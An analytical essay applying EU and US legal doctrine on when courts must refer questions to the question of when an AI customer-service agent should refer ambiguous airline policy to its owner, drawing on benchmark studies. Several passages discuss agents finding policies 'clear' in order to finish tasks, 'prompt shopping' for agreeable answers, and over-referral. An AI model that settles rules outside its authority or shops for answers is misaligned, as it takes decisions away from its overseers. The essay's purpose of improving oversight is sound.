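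He also finds a deeper inconsistency about whose doubt counts. In *Intermodal Transports* and *X and van Dijk*, the Court mostly relied on the judge's own view of whether the answer was obvious. In *Ferreira da Silva*, *Commission v France* (2018) and the French environmental case, with its "slightest doubt" standard, the Court looked at what the judge should have noticed. In *Commission v France*, it held France responsible for its highest administrative court's failure to refer.

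An organization has good reason to follow the *Ferreira da Silva* approach with its agents. The Hoge Raad outranked the lower court that had doubts, and part of its job was to keep Dutch case-law consistent. One copy of an agent doesn't outrank another, so if a copy referred the upgrade question this morning, a copy that gets the same question in the afternoon has no special authority to call the answer obvious.

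The customs case is also a poor guide for agents, because the foreign customs office had no authority over the judge, while an agent may well work under the supervisor who interpreted a rule differently in a note. Even for courts, Millet doubts that only disagreement among judges should matter. For example, if a ministry has interpreted a tax rule one way in a circular and the court wants to interpret it another way, he thinks the court should treat that as a sign of reasonable doubt. An agent could do the same when its reading of a rule conflicts with an airline's help page or staff training notes.

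### How French courts used clarity to avoid asking

*Acte clair* began as a French legal device unrelated to the EU. In principle, only the French foreign minister could interpret a treaty, and the courts applied the minister's interpretation to the case. But a court could avoid asking the minister by saying that the treaty's meaning was clear and there was nothing to interpret. According to Bobek, the courts used this theory to strengthen their powers of interpretation at the expense of the executive. In 1964, the Conseil d'État also began to use it to avoid the duty to refer questions to the Court of Justice, again to its own benefit. Bobek presumes that the Court of Justice adopted the device in *CILFIT* to bring this practice under control.

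The French judges had a respectable motive, since few people would want a government minister to decide what the law means in the middle of a lawsuit, especially one against the government. An agent has no comparable claim to independence from the policy owner, because the owner is given authority over the policy to keep the agent from having it.

Whoever decides that a text is clear also decides how far their own power to interpret it extends. A court that finds texts clear too readily takes over questions that belong to another body, perhaps in good faith, and that body may never find out because the questions are never referred to it. This lesson from the history applies more strongly to agents than to judges.

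An agent may tend to find a policy clear for reasons that have little to do with its text. If its developers reward it for completing tasks, and a referral delays the task or counts as a failure, training will favor readings that let it carry on. When Claude Opus 4.5 approved the upgrade route, it had no way to ask, and it could solve the customer's problem itself only by finding that the policy permitted the change. The airline should therefore not treat the model's finding as independent evidence that the policy is clear, though this doesn't show that the reading was wrong or that the incentive produced it.

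An agent can also be biased toward asking too often. If its developers punish every breach of policy, it may find doubt in clear rules, and the policy owner will then spend time confirming them.

### The unicorn and other complaints

Bobek quotes several earlier Advocates General who thought the *CILFIT* test unworkable. Francis Jacobs did not accept that national courts had to examine every measure in every official language, and observed that the Court of Justice rarely seemed to do so itself. He warned that the test, if applied strictly, would send every question of EU law before a court of last instance to the Court of Justice. Christine Stix-Hackl called the language comparison a "practically intolerable burden". Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer thought the test had been unworkable from the start and was "preposterous" by 2005. Nils Wahl thought a court was extremely unlikely to come across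 a true *acte clair*.

Bobek argues that the system works only because nobody applies *CILFIT*, "certainly not to its letter". French supreme courts often ask whether a question of EU law presents a "serious difficulty", which is a much looser standard. Some national constitutional courts review failures to refer, but they look for interpretations that are arbitrary or obviously untenable. In the cases on disagreement, the Court of Justice itself did not go through its own criteria when it decided whether the answer could count as obvious.

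He thinks the national courts were right not to apply the test literally. If they had behaved like the Good Soldier Švejk, the hero of a Czech comic novel who causes havoc by following orders to the letter, the Court's annual caseload would have gained several zeros and the system would soon have collapsed. This is probably the most important point in his opinion for anyone who wants to borrow the test. *CILFIT* has lasted because experienced judges knew when not to take it literally. A language model given the same test may follow it to the letter and send the policy owner far too many questions, or it may apply a looser standard that nobody chose.

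Bobek also objects to the logic of the exception. The duty to refer exists to keep case-law uniform, but *acte clair* depends mainly on one judge's doubts about one case. A judge may feel certain about a reading that other courts reject, or hesitate over a detail that will never matter again.

Wahl argued that a court of last instance should be entitled to decide alone if it is sure enough of its reading to take "the responsibility (and possibly the blame)". That is a sensible rule for judges, who publish reasons under their own names and have reputations to lose. It gives little protection against an overconfident AI agent working for an airline, because the airline takes the blame for what the agent does.

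### Bobek's replacement

Bobek proposed that a court of last instance should have to refer a question when three conditions are all met. The case must raise a general question of interpretation, the provision must have more than one reasonably possible reading, and existing case-law must not supply the answer. The first and third conditions correspond to checks an agent will already have made, whether the question is likely to arise again and whether a ruling covers it. The second condition replaces *acte clair*.

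Under *CILFIT*, a judge can refer a question by saying, in effect, "I do not know". Bobek wants the judge to be able to say "these are the alternatives I have to choose from". Doubt or lack of knowledge alone would not create a duty to refer, but two or more plausible readings would create a strict one. The judge need not argue through all the readings or say which is better, so a strong preference for one would not excuse the judge from asking.

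Alternative readings can come from the parties, earlier judgments or the judge. If courts have adopted different readings in final decisions, the next court of last instance that detects the conflict must refer the question, whether the decisions come from one country or several. Bobek gives less weight to disagreement within a single ongoing lawsuit, because the lower court may have made a mistake. Judges must respond to conflicts that somebody shows them, but he doesn't expect them to search for conflicting decisions in other countries, which would turn supreme courts into "comparative EU law research centres".

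The court whose power is at stake still decides which readings are reasonably possible, so a judge who wants to avoid a referral can dismiss the rival reading as far-fetched. Bobek's condition therefore doesn't remove the problem that the French courts exploited, but it makes evasion harder to hide, because other people can examine a rival reading more easily than a judge's report of feeling no doubt.

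Millet believes that the Court of Justice accepted this condition in substance. He reads the 2021 judgment to mean that several plausible interpretations create reasonable doubt, but merely possible ones do not. He takes "plausible" to mean not far-fetched in light of the text, context and purpose. The judgment can be read that way, but it also requires the alternatives to seem plausible to the national court concerned. The Court therefore adopted Bobek's focus on alternative interpretations, but its standard is less objective than he wanted.

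### Why the Court kept *CILFIT*

Before Bobek made his proposal, the Court had heard conflicting views on *CILFIT*. The German Government argued that the *CILFIT* criteria had held up over time, and the European Commission also saw no reason to revisit them. The French Government, whose position was closer to Bobek's, wanted the duty to refer to cover important questions and those likely to be read differently within the Union, but not questions of application. The Italian Government mainly wanted courts of last instance to consider the parties' questions and give reasons when rejecting them.

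The Court declined to replace the test. Millet had helped to prepare Bobek's draft, but he thinks the judges had good grounds. Some national constitutional courts were challenging the authority of EU law at the time, and a major change to the duty to refer might have unsettled the whole procedure. Overruling an established judgment also causes uncertainty and can damage a court's reputation, so a court should do it only when satisfied that the new rule is better. *CILFIT* also may not be so bad, since national courts all know it, its flexibility probably suits them, and they still send plenty of references.

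Hilpold (2026), in *Per Aspera ad Astra?*, also finds the exceptions hard to fault as written and says the problem is how they are applied. But she is less satisfied than Millet, arguing that the procedure will keep its structural limits as long as the criteria stay the same and individuals have no right to a reference.

Bobek had anticipated some of the objections. One was that his test would sacrifice uniformity. He replied that EU law has never been applied correctly in every case, so the Court would not be giving up anything it had. Another objection was that the test would neglect the parties, but he thought they could argue from competing readings more easily than from a judge's state of mind.

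Millet argues convincingly that the Court of Justice should leave *CILFIT* alone, but most of the argument depends on the Court's position. An airline writing its first referral instructions has no forty-year-old precedent to protect and no constitutional courts that might defy it. It also benefits less from flexibility. Supreme courts can handle a vague standard because they are few, experienced and used to explaining themselves to one another. The airline wants thousands of conversations to come out the same way, and a vague standard makes that less likely.

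### An instruction based on *CILFIT*

An organization that wanted to use the *CILFIT* test, as the Court revised it in 2021, could give its agent something like this:

> An agent should apply a rule without asking only if it is convinced that the rule's meaning would be equally obvious to the policy owner and to everyone else who makes final decisions under it. The agent should consider any other versions of the rule that it knows of, any special meaning the terms have in this policy, the surrounding rules and the rule's purpose. It should take particular care if it knows that others have read the rule differently.

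For the airline's agent, the other versions might be a translation of the policy or the fare conditions on the website. If the website says that basic economy tickets "cannot be changed after purchase", that supports the view that the ban depends on the ticket the passenger first bought. The agent needn't search every document the airline has published, but it shouldn't ignore a difference that a passenger points out and the agent can confirm.

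At many real airlines, "basic economy" is a cheap fare with restrictions, and passengers who buy it sit in the same cabin as economy passengers. The policy in the example instead treats a move between basic economy and economy as a change of *cabin*. That wording makes it easier to argue that basic economy's restrictions no longer apply to an upgraded passenger. But the cabin rule allows the upgrade only "without changing the flights", which supports the opposite reading.

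The policy's purpose doesn't settle the matter either. The airline may want to stop people from getting flexibility at the lowest price, in which case a passenger who pays for economy has paid for the flexibility too. Or it may want passengers on its cheapest tickets to travel on the flights they booked, and then an upgrade should not release them.

An agent that worked through all this carefully should conclude that the answer isn't obvious to everyone and refer the question to the policy owner. But the instruction depends on the agent imagining that someone else might disagree, and an agent that has persuaded itself of one reading may assume that others would reason the same way. If someone had asked Claude Opus 4.5 beforehand whether the benchmark's graders would accept the upgrade, it might well have said yes.

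### An instruction based on Bobek's conditions

The alternative test produces a different kind of instruction:

Before applying a rule, an agent should write down every reading that the wording, the surrounding rules and the purpose could reasonably support, including any raised by a customer or colleague that aren't far-fetched. It should ask the policy owner if two or more readings remain that would lead it to act differently, no ruling answers the question, and the question is likely to come up again. It should ask even if it strongly prefers one of the readings.

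In the airline example, the agent would list both the original-ticket reading and the current-cabin reading. Each has support in the text and a sensible purpose, so the agent must refer the question to the policy owner, even if it finds one reading more persuasive. This instruction would have been more likely to work with Claude Opus 4.5, which already had the material for both readings and only needed to keep both on the list.

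The two instructions give the same result for plain cases and different results for some awkward ones:

| Situation | *CILFIT* instruction | Instruction listing the readings |
|---|---|---|
| A basic economy passenger wants a later flight and won't upgrade | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same passenger argues that moving by one hour isn't a "change" | Refuse, because nobody else would find this plausible | Refuse, because the reading is far-fetched |
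| A passenger wants to upgrade and then change, and the agent is sure that everyone would allow it | Allow | Refer |
| The rule requires a "Q2 waiver", and the agent can't find out what that is | Refer | No duty to refer, because there are no competing readings |
| A musician with an economy ticket wants to change the basic economy seat booked for a cello, and the agent doubts that the ban covers luggage | Refer | No duty to refer, if the question is unlikely to come up again |

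The waiver case shows a gap in Bobek's test. A judge who doesn't understand a term in a directive can research it, with help from the parties' lawyers, until they find some possible readings. But an agent that meets unexplained company jargon may have nothing to research. An airline should therefore also require an agent to ask when it cannot form any reading it could defend.

The cello case is less worrying, because the agent may still ask and a wrong answer would affect very few passengers.

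The greater risk with the second instruction is that the agent will refer too many questions. Language models are good at producing alternative readings, and one told to look for them could probably find a second meaning even in "no pets in the cabin". Passengers who are about to be refused will suggest more, since they have a reason to call the rule ambiguous. Only the word "reasonably" limits which readings count. The airline can clarify that limit by adding examples to the instruction, such as the one-hour change for a reading to dismiss and the upgrade for a reading to keep.

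The *CILFIT* test could help here. An agent would list the readings as Bobek suggests, and drop one as far-fetched only if it was convinced that the policy owner would find it equally far-fetched. It would still have to predict what someone else thinks, but predicting the owner's reaction to a specific sentence is easier than predicting whether everyone who applies the policy would find its meaning obvious.

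## Checking clarity against evidence beyond the agent's own confidence

Whichever instruction an airline adopts, its agent has to judge how other people would read the policy before it can call a rule obvious or dismiss a rival reading as far-fetched. Experiments show that people, including judges, are bad at this, and tests of language models give little reason to rely on a single model's answer, so an agent needs evidence from outside its own reasoning. The experiments on people did not test AI, so applying their results to agents is an inference.

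### How preferences color a reading

Someone who calls a statute ambiguous may mean that they are unsure what it says, or that readers in general would disagree about it, however sure each of them is. Three American lawyers, Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, surveyed nearly 1,000 law students and found that the difference matters in practice, according to their abstract, reproduced in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). When students were asked simply whether a statute was ambiguous, their answers depended on who they thought should win, and those with strong preferences were much less likely to see any ambiguity. When the question was whether ordinary readers would find the statute ambiguous, the answers did not depend on preferences in this way.

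In a later study, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani asked more than 1,500 law students, most in their first semester, what disputed statutes meant. The students read short accounts of cases that had reached the US Supreme Court. In one, a drug dealer had offered his gun to an undercover officer in exchange for cocaine, and the students had to say whether he had "used" a firearm. In another, a man had sold a pornographic video with an underage performer, and the dispute was over whether the government had to prove that he knew the performer's age.

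Each student said which side should win as a matter of policy and then, setting that preference aside, which side had the better reading of the statute. The researchers varied the wording of the second question, asking some students which reading best fitted the statute's ordinary meaning, others which reading the drafters intended, and others which reading ordinary readers of English would choose.

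In the video case, the share of students who chose the seller's reading as the ordinary meaning ranged from 16% to 89%, depending on whom they wanted to win. When the question was about ordinary readers, the range shrank to between 57% and 63%. The other cases showed the same effect, but weaker. With the cases pooled, a one-point change in a student's preference went with a shift of about half a point in their reading when the question was about ordinary meaning or the drafters' intent, and about a fifth of a point when it was about ordinary readers. Preferences and readings were both measured on four-point scales.

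The result on drafters' intent matters most for an agent, because the policy owner often drafted the policy. Farnsworth and colleagues suspect that the students imagined a sensible legislator who thought much as they did. An agent that asks itself what the policy owner would say could likewise imagine an owner who thinks as it does. This risk applies to the question proposed at the end of the previous section for dismissing far-fetched readings.

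In two of the cases, the students also predicted how a court would rule, which is close to what *CILFIT* requires of a judge. These predictions followed their preferences too, although in the regressions the effect was less than half as strong as it was for their answers about drafters' intent.

Asking about ordinary readers only partly removes the bias. In two of the four cases, the students' answers still clearly tracked their preferences. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2013), a journal article on the same research, says only that this wording "helps". An unbiased answer can also be wrong. Farnsworth and colleagues admit they could not check the students' answers against what ordinary readers think, because ordinary readers have preferences too.

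### Judges who overestimate agreement

An interpreter with no stake in the outcome can still overestimate how many others share their reading, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) tested for it with 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park and 64 judges attending a conference.

Each participant read one of two insurance disputes, both modelled on questions that had divided real courts. In one, workers testing sandblasting equipment fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, builders at a ski lodge set off dynamite, the shock damaged a house a quarter of a mile away, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. Participants answered yes, no or can't decide, then estimated how many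 out of 100 people like themselves would agree.

| Group and answer | Actual share giving this answer | Average share they expected to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople: pollution | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| Laypeople: not pollution | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Judges: pollution | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| Judges: not pollution | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Laypeople: earth movement | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| Laypeople: not earth movement | 40.0% | 63.1% |
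| Judges: earth movement | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| Judges: not earth movement | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The judges who thought there was no earth movement estimated the size of their majority almost exactly. But the judges in the minority expected nearly the same level of agreement, so a judge's estimate was almost useless for telling which side that judge was on. The minorities were small, with only four judges in the pollution case and seven in the other, but the laypeople showed the same bias in larger groups. Most participants were moderately or very confident in their answers.

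For the laypeople, Solan and colleagues also varied whether answering yes would make the insurer pay or excuse it from paying. This made no significant difference, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on wanting a particular result. They also describe a 1993 experiment in which warning people about false consensus bias did not reduce it. If agents are like people in this respect, adding "remember that others may disagree" to their instructions will do little to reduce the bias.

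Considering how others would read a rule can reduce the influence of the interpreter's own wishes, but the interpreter will probably still overestimate how many people agree. It is more reliable to find out what others actually think. Solan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for courts, that disagreement among judges is better evidence of ambiguity than any one judge's confidence.

### Models that change their answer when the question changes

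An agent can easily ask language models for other opinions, but a model's opinion may depend on how the agent words the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models. They asked about each dispute in nine ways, including "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question ending "no or yes", and whether the model disagreed that John was not covered. The model gave the same answer under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

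That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Some of the wordings contain double negatives that confuse people too, and one slip is enough to prevent a unanimous result across all nine. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases.

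Consistent answers could also be meaningless. Under the plain yes-or-no wording, three models gave the same answer to every dispute, regardless of the facts. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to a stopped clock.

The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans whose answers an earlier study had collected. With its best prompt wording and a cutoff tuned to the human data, GPT-4 matched the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, an artist filled an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage under a clause on water escaping from an "internal source", but only 17% of people favored coverage.

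These were old models, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond learning from text and following instructions. An airline should not assume that current agents are equally unstable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 newer models on a different task, grading text. It put each question to a model in two wordings and also repeated each wording unchanged, to separate the effect of rewording from the model's ordinary inconsistency.

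When the models judged whether a statement was accurate, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did. When they rated the coherence of a summary from one to five, it reduced agreement by 18.1 points, averaged over the models that were steady enough to measure. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same yes-or-no answer 99% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 96% when it changed, but its agreement on coherence ratings fell from 92% to 74%. An agent should therefore ask other models to choose between two readings of the policy rather than rate its clarity, because a rating would probably be less stable.

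Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that a model contradicted itself more often when running inside an agent's software than when they queried it directly. An agent that consults other models should probably send them only the question.

### Four agents under a real returns policy

The insurance disputes and grading tasks each called for a single answer. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to hold a conversation and then act. They looked for ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy, such as the condition that an item be "unused", and wrote 40 return requests whose outcome depended on at least one of them. Ten simulated customers with different personalities made each request, giving 400 scenarios. Four models played the customer-service agent: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

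A conversation could end in seven ways, including a full refund, a replacement, a refusal and a transfer to a human. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and all four reached different outcomes in 13.3%. Models choosing at random among the seven outcomes would all agree about 0.3% of the time and all differ about 35% of the time, so the policy guided them, but only loosely.

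The researchers ran each model three times on a sample of scenarios. Two runs reached the same outcome 28.6% of the time for gpt-oss-120b and 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1. Borkakoty and colleagues see the higher agreement within models as a sign that each model interprets the policy in its own way. But they compare agreement between two runs with agreement among four models, which is harder to reach. If a model split evenly between two outcomes, half of all pairs of its runs would agree, but only one in eight sets of four would. Part of the disagreement among models may therefore be the same instability that each model showed alone.

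The 4.2% figure also includes disagreements that have nothing to do with the policy's meaning. For example, two agents might agree that a jacket counts as unused, but one might offer a refund and the other a replacement. Still, the policy seems to cause much of the disagreement. Two people who marked which outcomes were plausible for ten of the tasks, without seeing any model's answer, also disagreed substantially.

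In all four models that Borkakoty and colleagues tested, agents with a "very helpful" persona refused fewer returns than agents with a "direct" one. This resembles the finding about the law students, but the experiment measured outcomes, so it doesn't prove that the persona changed how the agents read the policy. Still, an airline that tells its agent to be helpful should consider that the instruction may influence how the agent reads the fare rules, much as a preference would.

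The researchers also gave the agents a definite rule for each ambiguity. The agents' scores for following the policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The gain is modest, but it suggests that rulings would help.

### Seventeen gaps in two policies

The airline example comes from a policy in the benchmark τ²-bench. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) has since audited that policy and the benchmark's retail policy, asking four questions about each clause. Does it cover the situation? Does it deal with edge cases? Does it combine with other clauses in only one way? Does it rely on something the policy never states?

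This turned up 17 gaps, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy, before Cao looked at any agent's behaviour. Cao then examined 1,968 runs, in which GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times. The gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks.

Two of the seven tasks involve the upgrade question. In one, the agents gave the expected answer in one of 12 attempts. In the other, they gave it in six of 12: GPT-5 in two of its four attempts, Kimi in three and Mistral in one. So no model was consistent in the second task, even though the policy and request stayed the same.

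The agents succeeded 37% of the time on the seven tasks, compared with 51% on the other airline tasks, and their results varied more from one attempt to the next. GPT-5 had the highest success rate on the other tasks, 64.5%, and the largest drop on the seven, to 32.1%. Cao argues from this drop that the seven tasks weren't simply harder, since a stronger model should cope better with hard tasks. That is plausible, but it rests on seven tasks and on Cao's judgment of which readings a competent agent could defend.

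Cao compares these results to a split between US appeals courts that read the same statute differently. The sources themselves rarely make this comparison between courts and agents.

The retail policy had gaps too, but the software kept them from affecting the outcome. For example, the policy does not specify whether a customer who has changed the items in an order may later cancel it. But once an agent makes that change, the order is no longer "pending", and the system rejects any further change. An airline booking, however, keeps its status after a change, so an agent can upgrade the cabin and then try to move the flight. The airline policy also warns that "the API does not check" whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation, so the agent alone must enforce those rules.

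Cao suggests that complicated policies are harder to build into software, so the agent has to settle more of their gaps. The audit compares only two policies, so it can't separate the effect of complexity from the effect of weak checks. An agent may not need to refer a doubt about the policy if the system allows only one course of action. But the system then enforces its programmer's reading of the policy, and the programmer may never have asked the policy owner.

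Correcting cases without interpreting the rule can leave the answers inconsistent, as happened in τ³-bench, the benchmark's later version. Its maintainers revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified independently. They changed the customers' instructions or the expected answers but left the policy as it was. The expected answer in one of the two upgrade tasks is now to allow the upgrade followed by a flight change, while in the other it is to refuse, so an agent that used these answers as precedents would find a contradiction. Cao points out that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any later ones.

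### A check the agent can run

These findings support a procedure, which I will not present as tested, since it combines methods from separate studies.

The agent first writes down the strongest case for the reading it is inclined to reject. Cao's four questions are a good guide for this. In the airline example, the third question, about how clauses combine, exposes the problem. An agent that finds no rival reading shouldn't take this as proof that none exists. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on the same 30 business scenarios and found that they differed in how well they detected ambiguity.

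Next, the agent searches transcripts, staff notes and complaint decisions for signs that the policy has been applied inconsistently. This takes little effort and may settle the matter. If the airline's agents have allowed the upgrade route in 40 conversations and refused it in 25, that split already creates enough doubt to refer the question.

American courts disagree about how much weight such a record deserves. In 1934, an Ohio court held that the question of whether an insurance clause is ambiguous "ceases to be an open one" once courts in many places have reached conflicting conclusions about it. In 1992, a federal appeals court applying Ohio law had to decide whether fumes from a leaking furnace were "pollution". It refused to call the pollution clause ambiguous merely because other courts had applied it differently. Solan and colleagues' results support the 1934 approach, because a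 judge who finds a clause clear is likely to overestimate how many others would read it the same way.

Disagreement between the parties is weaker evidence of ambiguity. Courts generally don't treat a contract as ambiguous just because the two sides read it differently, since either side could then create an ambiguity by claiming to see one. Garner's *Ambiguity in Law* likewise argues that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity, but that persistent disagreement among careful readers is evidence of it. The agent should therefore give more weight to conflicting decisions by people or agents who had nothing to gain than to a passenger's argument.

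If the record shows no conflict, the agent puts the question to several models, in more than one wording. The airline should write these wordings in advance, because Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until a model gives the answer they want. An agent trying to finish a task could do this without intending to cheat. Each wording should set out both readings and leave out the passenger's story, the agent's own view and any instruction to be helpful. At least one should ask how staff who apply the policy would read it, because the law students' answers were less biased when the question was about ordinary readers.

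Each model should answer each wording more than once and should also answer control questions with obvious answers. Solan and colleagues used similar controls in a pilot study, where 92% of participants correctly classified a toxic leak as pollution or a spilled coffee as not pollution. The controls should include one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, so that a model that always gives the same answer will fail one of them.

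If the models still disagree consistently, the agent should refer the question to the policy owner. It should not adopt the majority's answer, because the models are used to check whether the text is in doubt and have no authority to settle its meaning.

### The upgrade question with counts

Suppose the airline tests three models from different developers with four wordings of the question, running each wording twice on each model, for 24 answers in all. The invented results below show how many times each model answered that the ban on flight changes still covers a passenger who has upgraded.

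| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ban still apply, yes or no? | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Does the ban depend on (1) the original ticket or (2) the current cabin? | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| The same question with the options reversed | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| How would staff who apply this policy read it? | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

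Model A and Model B give opposite readings under every wording, which is enough reason to refer the question to the policy owner. Under a simple vote, the agent would instead refuse the change, because the count favors the ban by 13 to 11.

Model C's answers to those two wordings add little evidence because they reflect the order of the options. It picked the second option each time, whichever reading that was. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of bias is strongest when two options are close in quality, so Model C's choices may also be a faint sign of doubt.

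The airline also needs to know how often the models answer wrongly when a rule is clear. Suppose it asks them two control questions, whether a basic economy passenger who hasn't upgraded may change flights and whether a passenger who bought an economy ticket may. With the same models, wordings and repeats, it gets 24 answers to each question, and 47 of the 48 are correct. At that error rate, if errors are independent, about 40% of clear questions would produce at least one wrong answer in 24. An agent that referred a question whenever a single answer differed would therefore send the policy owner many clear questions.

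When a single answer dissents, a better rule is to rerun the question and refer it to the policy owner only if the dissent recurs more often than errors do on the controls. In the case of the passenger who argues that moving a flight by one hour isn't a "change", the agent can apply the ban if 23 of 24 answers reject the argument, the one dissent doesn't recur on reruns, and the agent's search found no past divergence.

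The airline can run this check once for each question instead of for every passenger, store the result, and repeat the check when the policy or the models change.

### When the models agree

Agreement among models is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent readers. Models learn from similar text and may make similar mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models from seven families, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Using models from different developers may not solve this. In the returns experiment, the three OpenAI models agreed with one another no more than they agreed with the model from another developer, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how independent its reading is.

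In Cao's audit, models agreed on a reading that the benchmark scored as wrong. The airline policy lets an agent compensate certain customers with a certificate "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling". The agents took this to mean that a customer must change or cancel a booking first, so they withheld the certificate, but the benchmark's correct answer was to issue it. All 12 attempts failed in one task and 11 of 12 failed in another, although the three models came from developers in the United States, China and Europe. A panel of these models would probably have called the clause clear, and the agent would have applied the wrong reading without asking.

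An airline can estimate how often this happens by giving the panel questions that the policy owner has already answered, without showing it the rulings. If the models were unanimous on 50 of those questions and the owner had ruled the other way on five, the unanimous answers would have been wrong one time in ten. The questions that reach an owner are harder than average, so the error rate on routine questions should be lower. But the airline would at least have measured how often the panel agrees with the owner, which it can't learn from agreement among the models.

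## Deciding whether to ask when asking is optional

An agent that finds real doubt in a policy may either refer the question or decide it itself, as long as someone with authority over the policy will see the decision in time to correct it. American federal judges have this choice whenever state law is unclear, because they have no general duty to certify, and they have been explaining for decades how they make it. Applying their explanations to AI agents is an inference.

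### Predicting the answer instead

A federal judge who doesn't certify a question has to predict how the state's highest court would rule. Lawyers call this an "*Erie* guess" after the 1938 case. Clerkin (2021), in *Predicated Predictions*, explains that the judge asks what the state court would hold today rather than mechanically applying its past decisions, and occasionally predicts that it would abandon one of its precedents. The aim is to keep the outcome from depending on whether a case is in state or federal court.

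Judges can still guess differently about the same question. Trial Magazine describes three federal decisions on whether Illinois would hold the maker of a brand-name drug liable to patients who took a generic version. Two trial courts in Illinois predicted that it would, and a federal appeals court outside the state predicted that it would not.

Prediction is still a sensible standard for an agent that decides alone, because it makes the agent consider what the policy owner would say rather than what the agent thinks would be best for the passenger. But in experiments by Farnsworth and colleagues, law students' own preferences influenced their answers about what drafters intended, and the same could happen when an agent predicts a policy owner's answer. The agent should therefore base its prediction on past rulings and published explanations. It also has less excuse than a judge for predicting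 that the owner would reverse an earlier ruling, since it can usually ask the owner.

### What a state requires before it will answer

Every state except North Carolina lets its highest court answer certified questions from federal courts. Most based their rules on a model statute, the Uniform Certification of Questions of Law Act. Under its 1995 version, the court can answer a question if the answer may determine an issue in the pending case and no state appellate decision, constitutional provision or statute already controls the point.

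*Avoiding Rejection* (Koehn Breland, 2024) describes how states have varied both conditions. In Missouri the answer need only be potentially relevant to the case, while Tennessee, Texas and New York require it to be determinative. Wyoming is the strictest and will answer only if the federal trial court has nothing left to do but apply the answer and enter judgment. On the second condition, some states treat only their highest court's decisions as controlling, so a federal judge can certify a question that a lower state appeals court has already answered.

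These conditions resemble the checks for relevance and earlier rulings that an agent will already have made, but an organization can choose among the variations. Wyoming's version would suit a policy owner with very little time, because the agent would have to resolve everything else in the conversation first. Missouri's would suit an owner who wants to hear about problems early. If only the owner's rulings count as controlling, an agent can still refer a question to the owner after a supervisor has answered it in a staff memo, which seems right if supervisors have no authority to interpret the policy.

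A question that meets the conditions is only eligible. The federal judge still has to decide whether to send it.

### The Supreme Court's guidance

In *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974), federal judges in New York had to apply Florida law to a dispute over a company officer who leaked confidential earnings projections. It was unclear whether Florida would treat the leak as a misuse of the company's property, and the appeals court made its own prediction. The U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside and told the appeals court to consider certifying the question to Florida.

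The Court left certification to the federal court's "sound discretion", even when state law is in doubt. It thought certification particularly appropriate here because the question was new, Florida law was very unsettled, and the judges predicting it were in distant New York, "outsiders" without everyday exposure to Florida law. The Court also cited an earlier holding that difficulty in working out state law does not by itself justify making the parties start another lawsuit in a state court.

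In *Certification Comes of Age*, Ripple and Gallagher (2020) draw three considerations from the case: whether certifying will save time and resources, whether the federal judges know the state's law and interests, and whether asking will build cooperation by letting the state develop its own law. The second applies directly to agents. A general-purpose model that an airline deployed last week is an outsider, however much it knows about airlines, because it has read the policy but has no experience of how staff apply it. It should probably ask more often in its first months than later, when it has past rulings to work from.

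*Arizonans for Official English v. Arizona* (1997) concerned an amendment to Arizona's constitution that made English the language of state business. The state's attorney general read it narrowly, as leaving employees free to use other languages when serving the public. The federal appeals court rejected that reading and struck the amendment down without asking Arizona's highest court what it meant, because it saw no unique circumstances that called for certifying the question. The Supreme Court clearly rebuked the appeals court, saying that a federal court doesn't need unique circumstances to certify, only a novel and unsettled question of state law. This remark did not decide the case, which the Court dismissed because the employee who had brought it no longer worked for the state.

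In *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), a police officer hit by an object at a Baton Rouge protest sued the organizer, who had not thrown it. The appeals court predicted that Louisiana law would allow the claim and held that the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, did not bar it. The Supreme Court decided that the appeals court should first have asked Louisiana's highest court whether state law allowed the claim. It relied both on the need for the state's own policy judgment and on the fact that a "no" would have made it unnecessary to decide the constitutional question. The Court treated the situation as exceptional, so unsettled state law alone would not have been enough reason to ask.

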